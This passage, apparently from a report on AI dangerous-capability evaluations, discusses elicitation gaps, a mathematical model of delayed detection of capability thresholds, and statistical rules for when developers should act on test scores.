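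Another way is to estimate the effect of each missing factor and multiply the estimates. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, starting from a published score of 80.8% and applying nine downgrades, such as a weaker scaffold, no tools and less reasoning, which together reduce it to 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades are based on measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. The other six are estimates based on the nearest public comparisons. Multiplying also ignores interactions between the factors.

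Small changes in such estimates can reverse the judgement. Suppose the evaluator omitted three factors and thinks each omission keeps 90% of the possible score. The actor's rate would then be 0.30 / 0.9³, or about 0.41, which is below the threshold. If each omission keeps only 80%, the rate would be 0.30 / 0.8³, or about 0.59, which is above it.

Experiments that vary one factor across many models would give better data. McFadyen and colleagues show how widely the gain from a larger token budget differs between models, so their results can inform a margin for tokens. They did not vary the scaffold, so a margin for scaffolds needs other evidence.

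### A model of late detection

Poor tests can also delay the discovery that a threshold has been crossed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that each test is designed to detect a particular level. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

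Let y be the model's true level and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The chance that no test detects anything between some lower level a and the true level y is:

exp(−∫ r(u) du, from a to y)

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the tests fail to detect that a model at capability y has passed the danger threshold a with probability exp(−k(y − a)). For a threshold of 5 and a model that has reached 6, the chance of detection is 86% if k = 2 and 39% if k = 0.5.

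The estimate is too low on average because tests can miss real abilities. As models become more capable, the average shortfall approaches 1/k, which is half a level for k = 2 and two levels for k = 0.5. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but they define it as the estimate minus the true level, which is negative. An elicitation gap has the same effect as a low k, since a test can't detect an ability the evaluator failed to elicit.

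Their illustrative scenarios follow models that rise by one level per time step:

| Test sensitivity | Stronger tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every level | Average delay of 0.5 steps | Average delay of 1.5 steps, and just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing |
| Falls sharply above level 6 | About a 10% chance of never detecting it | 40% chance of never detecting it |

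The delays count only the cases in which the tests eventually detect the crossing. If the threshold lies above the point where testing becomes weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% for both sets of tests. Tests that are weak up to level 6 and strong above it usually detect the crossing eventually, but about one step later and with little warning beforehand. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. The numbers are invented to show how the model behaves, so they don't estimate how late real evaluators would be.

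The model assumes that an AI system always fails any test for a capability level above its true ability. Tests can then miss a dangerous capability but never indicate one that the system lacks. Bova and colleagues made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and suggest relaxing it.

False successes and selection bias both violate the assumption, and an estimate based on the highest detected level is especially sensitive to them. Suppose a model's true level is 4 and the tests between levels 5 and 10 wrongly report success at a rate of only 0.05 per level. The chance of at least one false alarm above the threshold is then 1 − exp(−0.05 × 5), or 22%. Adding tests for severe dangers would detect real ones sooner, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm unless grading improved.

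### Whether to act on the highest score

The main argument for acting on the highest observed score is that missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later finds that it helps attackers, nobody can recall the copies. A false alarm might delay the release by a few months, which is expensive but temporary. On this view, using a score that is too high on average is a sensible precaution.

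False alarms hold back useful models and weaken trust in later warnings. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to give outsiders the evidence to avoid both too much and too little caution, and an inflated score can't provide that evidence.

The invented case shows how differently the two rules behave. Suppose all 20 specifications have the same true success rate, their errors are independent, and the actor can do no better than that rate. One developer acts if the best score on the 40 development tasks is at least 0.50. Another acts if the 95% lower bound from the 60 held-out tasks is at least 0.50. The chances of acting are:

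| True success rate | Best development score | Held-out lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 94% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | Almost 100% | 45% |
| 0.70 | Almost 100% | 94% |

Comparing the highest score with the threshold almost never misses a real crossing, but it raises a false alarm 94% of the time when the true rate is 0.40. Using the lower bound instead almost eliminates false alarms, but misses a true rate of 0.60 more than half the time. Treating a bound below the threshold as proof of safety would therefore often be wrong, even with no elicitation gap.

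The extra caution from using the highest score depends on the number of specifications and tasks, not on the size of the harm. A developer who tried 100 prompts on 40 tasks would be more cautious than one who tried five prompts, even if both were testing for the same danger. A developer could also avoid a warning by trying fewer specifications.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing a danger by choosing a lower confidence level. At 80% confidence, the held-out bound reaches 0.50 at 34 passes instead of 37. If the true rate is 0.60, the chance of acting on it rises from 45% to 75%. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% if the true rate is 0.40, but can reach about 18% if it is just below 0.50.

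The developer can also decide by comparing the harm from a missed danger with the harm from a false alarm. If a missed danger is c times as bad, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + c), which is 10% when c = 9. The developer can't read this probability off a confidence bound, because it also depends on what they believed before the test and on how much elicitation remains untried. But because the cutoff can be this low, a developer may reasonably add safeguards even while the lower bound is far below the danger threshold.

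The developer should choose the confidence level and the margin before seeing the results. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. Under a tight deadline, they write, people dismiss early warnings as false positives and design new tests to justify the dismissal. A developer who has registered an 80% bound and a threshold of 0.50 can still overrule a warning, but must do it openly.
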